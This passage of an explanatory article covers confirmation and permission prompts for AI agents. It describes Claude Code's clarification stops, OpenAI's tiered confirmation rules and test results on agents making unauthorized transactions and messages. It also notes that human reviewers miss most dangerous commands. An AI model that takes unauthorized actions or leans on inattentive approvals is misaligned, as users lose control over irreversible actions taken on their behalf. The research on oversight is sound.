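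Claude Code also stopped to ask questions of its own, separately from the permission prompts. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When the researchers had Claude classify why it had stopped, the most common reasons were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%)
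- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

At many of these stops, the agent asks for something only the user can supply, so people have more reason to read the request than they would if it were for permission to run another routine command. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, as the web agents in Li and colleagues' tests sometimes did.

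Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because such a rule would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit from not having the rule, but its testers' low catch rate supports the argument.

### Actions that OpenAI's agents must confirm

An agent can ask less often by checking only before actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes an early web-browsing agent, sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For example, the agent could search for shoes without approval but needed approval to buy them.

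OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build such agents, now has three levels:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always confirm just before acting | Deleting data; sending a message; making a payment; changing who can open a file |
| Go ahead if the user's request clearly allowed it | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading, moving or renaming files |

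The agent should finish as much safe work as it can before asking, then explain the action and its risk. It may combine several imminent actions in one confirmation request, but only if they are already well defined. The rules don't mention confidence, so an agent that is certain the user wants to send an email still has to ask for confirmation.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked the user for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it. It did so for 99.9% of high-stakes messages and for every financial transaction and change to file permissions in the test. OpenAI considers 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

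OpenAI later tested whether its confirmation rules prevent harm by giving models simulated office work with and without the rules in their instructions. The tasks were worded ambiguously to lead the models into mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the models caused unwanted results.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, rules | GPT-6 Astra, no rules | GPT-6 Astra, rules |
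|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted result | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The rules more than halved the unwanted results for GPT-5.6 Sol and reduced unauthorized transactions by four-fifths. They made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which made few such mistakes without them. As agents improve, confirmation requests prevent fewer errors, so the case for asking depends more on how bad the remaining errors are and who has the right to decide.

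These tests measure the agent's behaviour, not the user's. An agent can ask before every payment and still pay the wrong person if the user approves without looking. OpenAI's rules should produce far fewer prompts than Claude Code's old default, and fewer prompts may help people stay attentive. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

A prompt's content may therefore matter as much as its frequency. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing whether the user could undo the action. A prompt might say that a command will permanently delete 4,000 customer records instead of showing only the command. Anthropic's testers saw ordinary prompts, so the experiment didn't measure how many more commands they would have caught with that information.

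Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This review adds protection only if the reviewer works out what each command will do before approving it, which few of the testers seem to have done.
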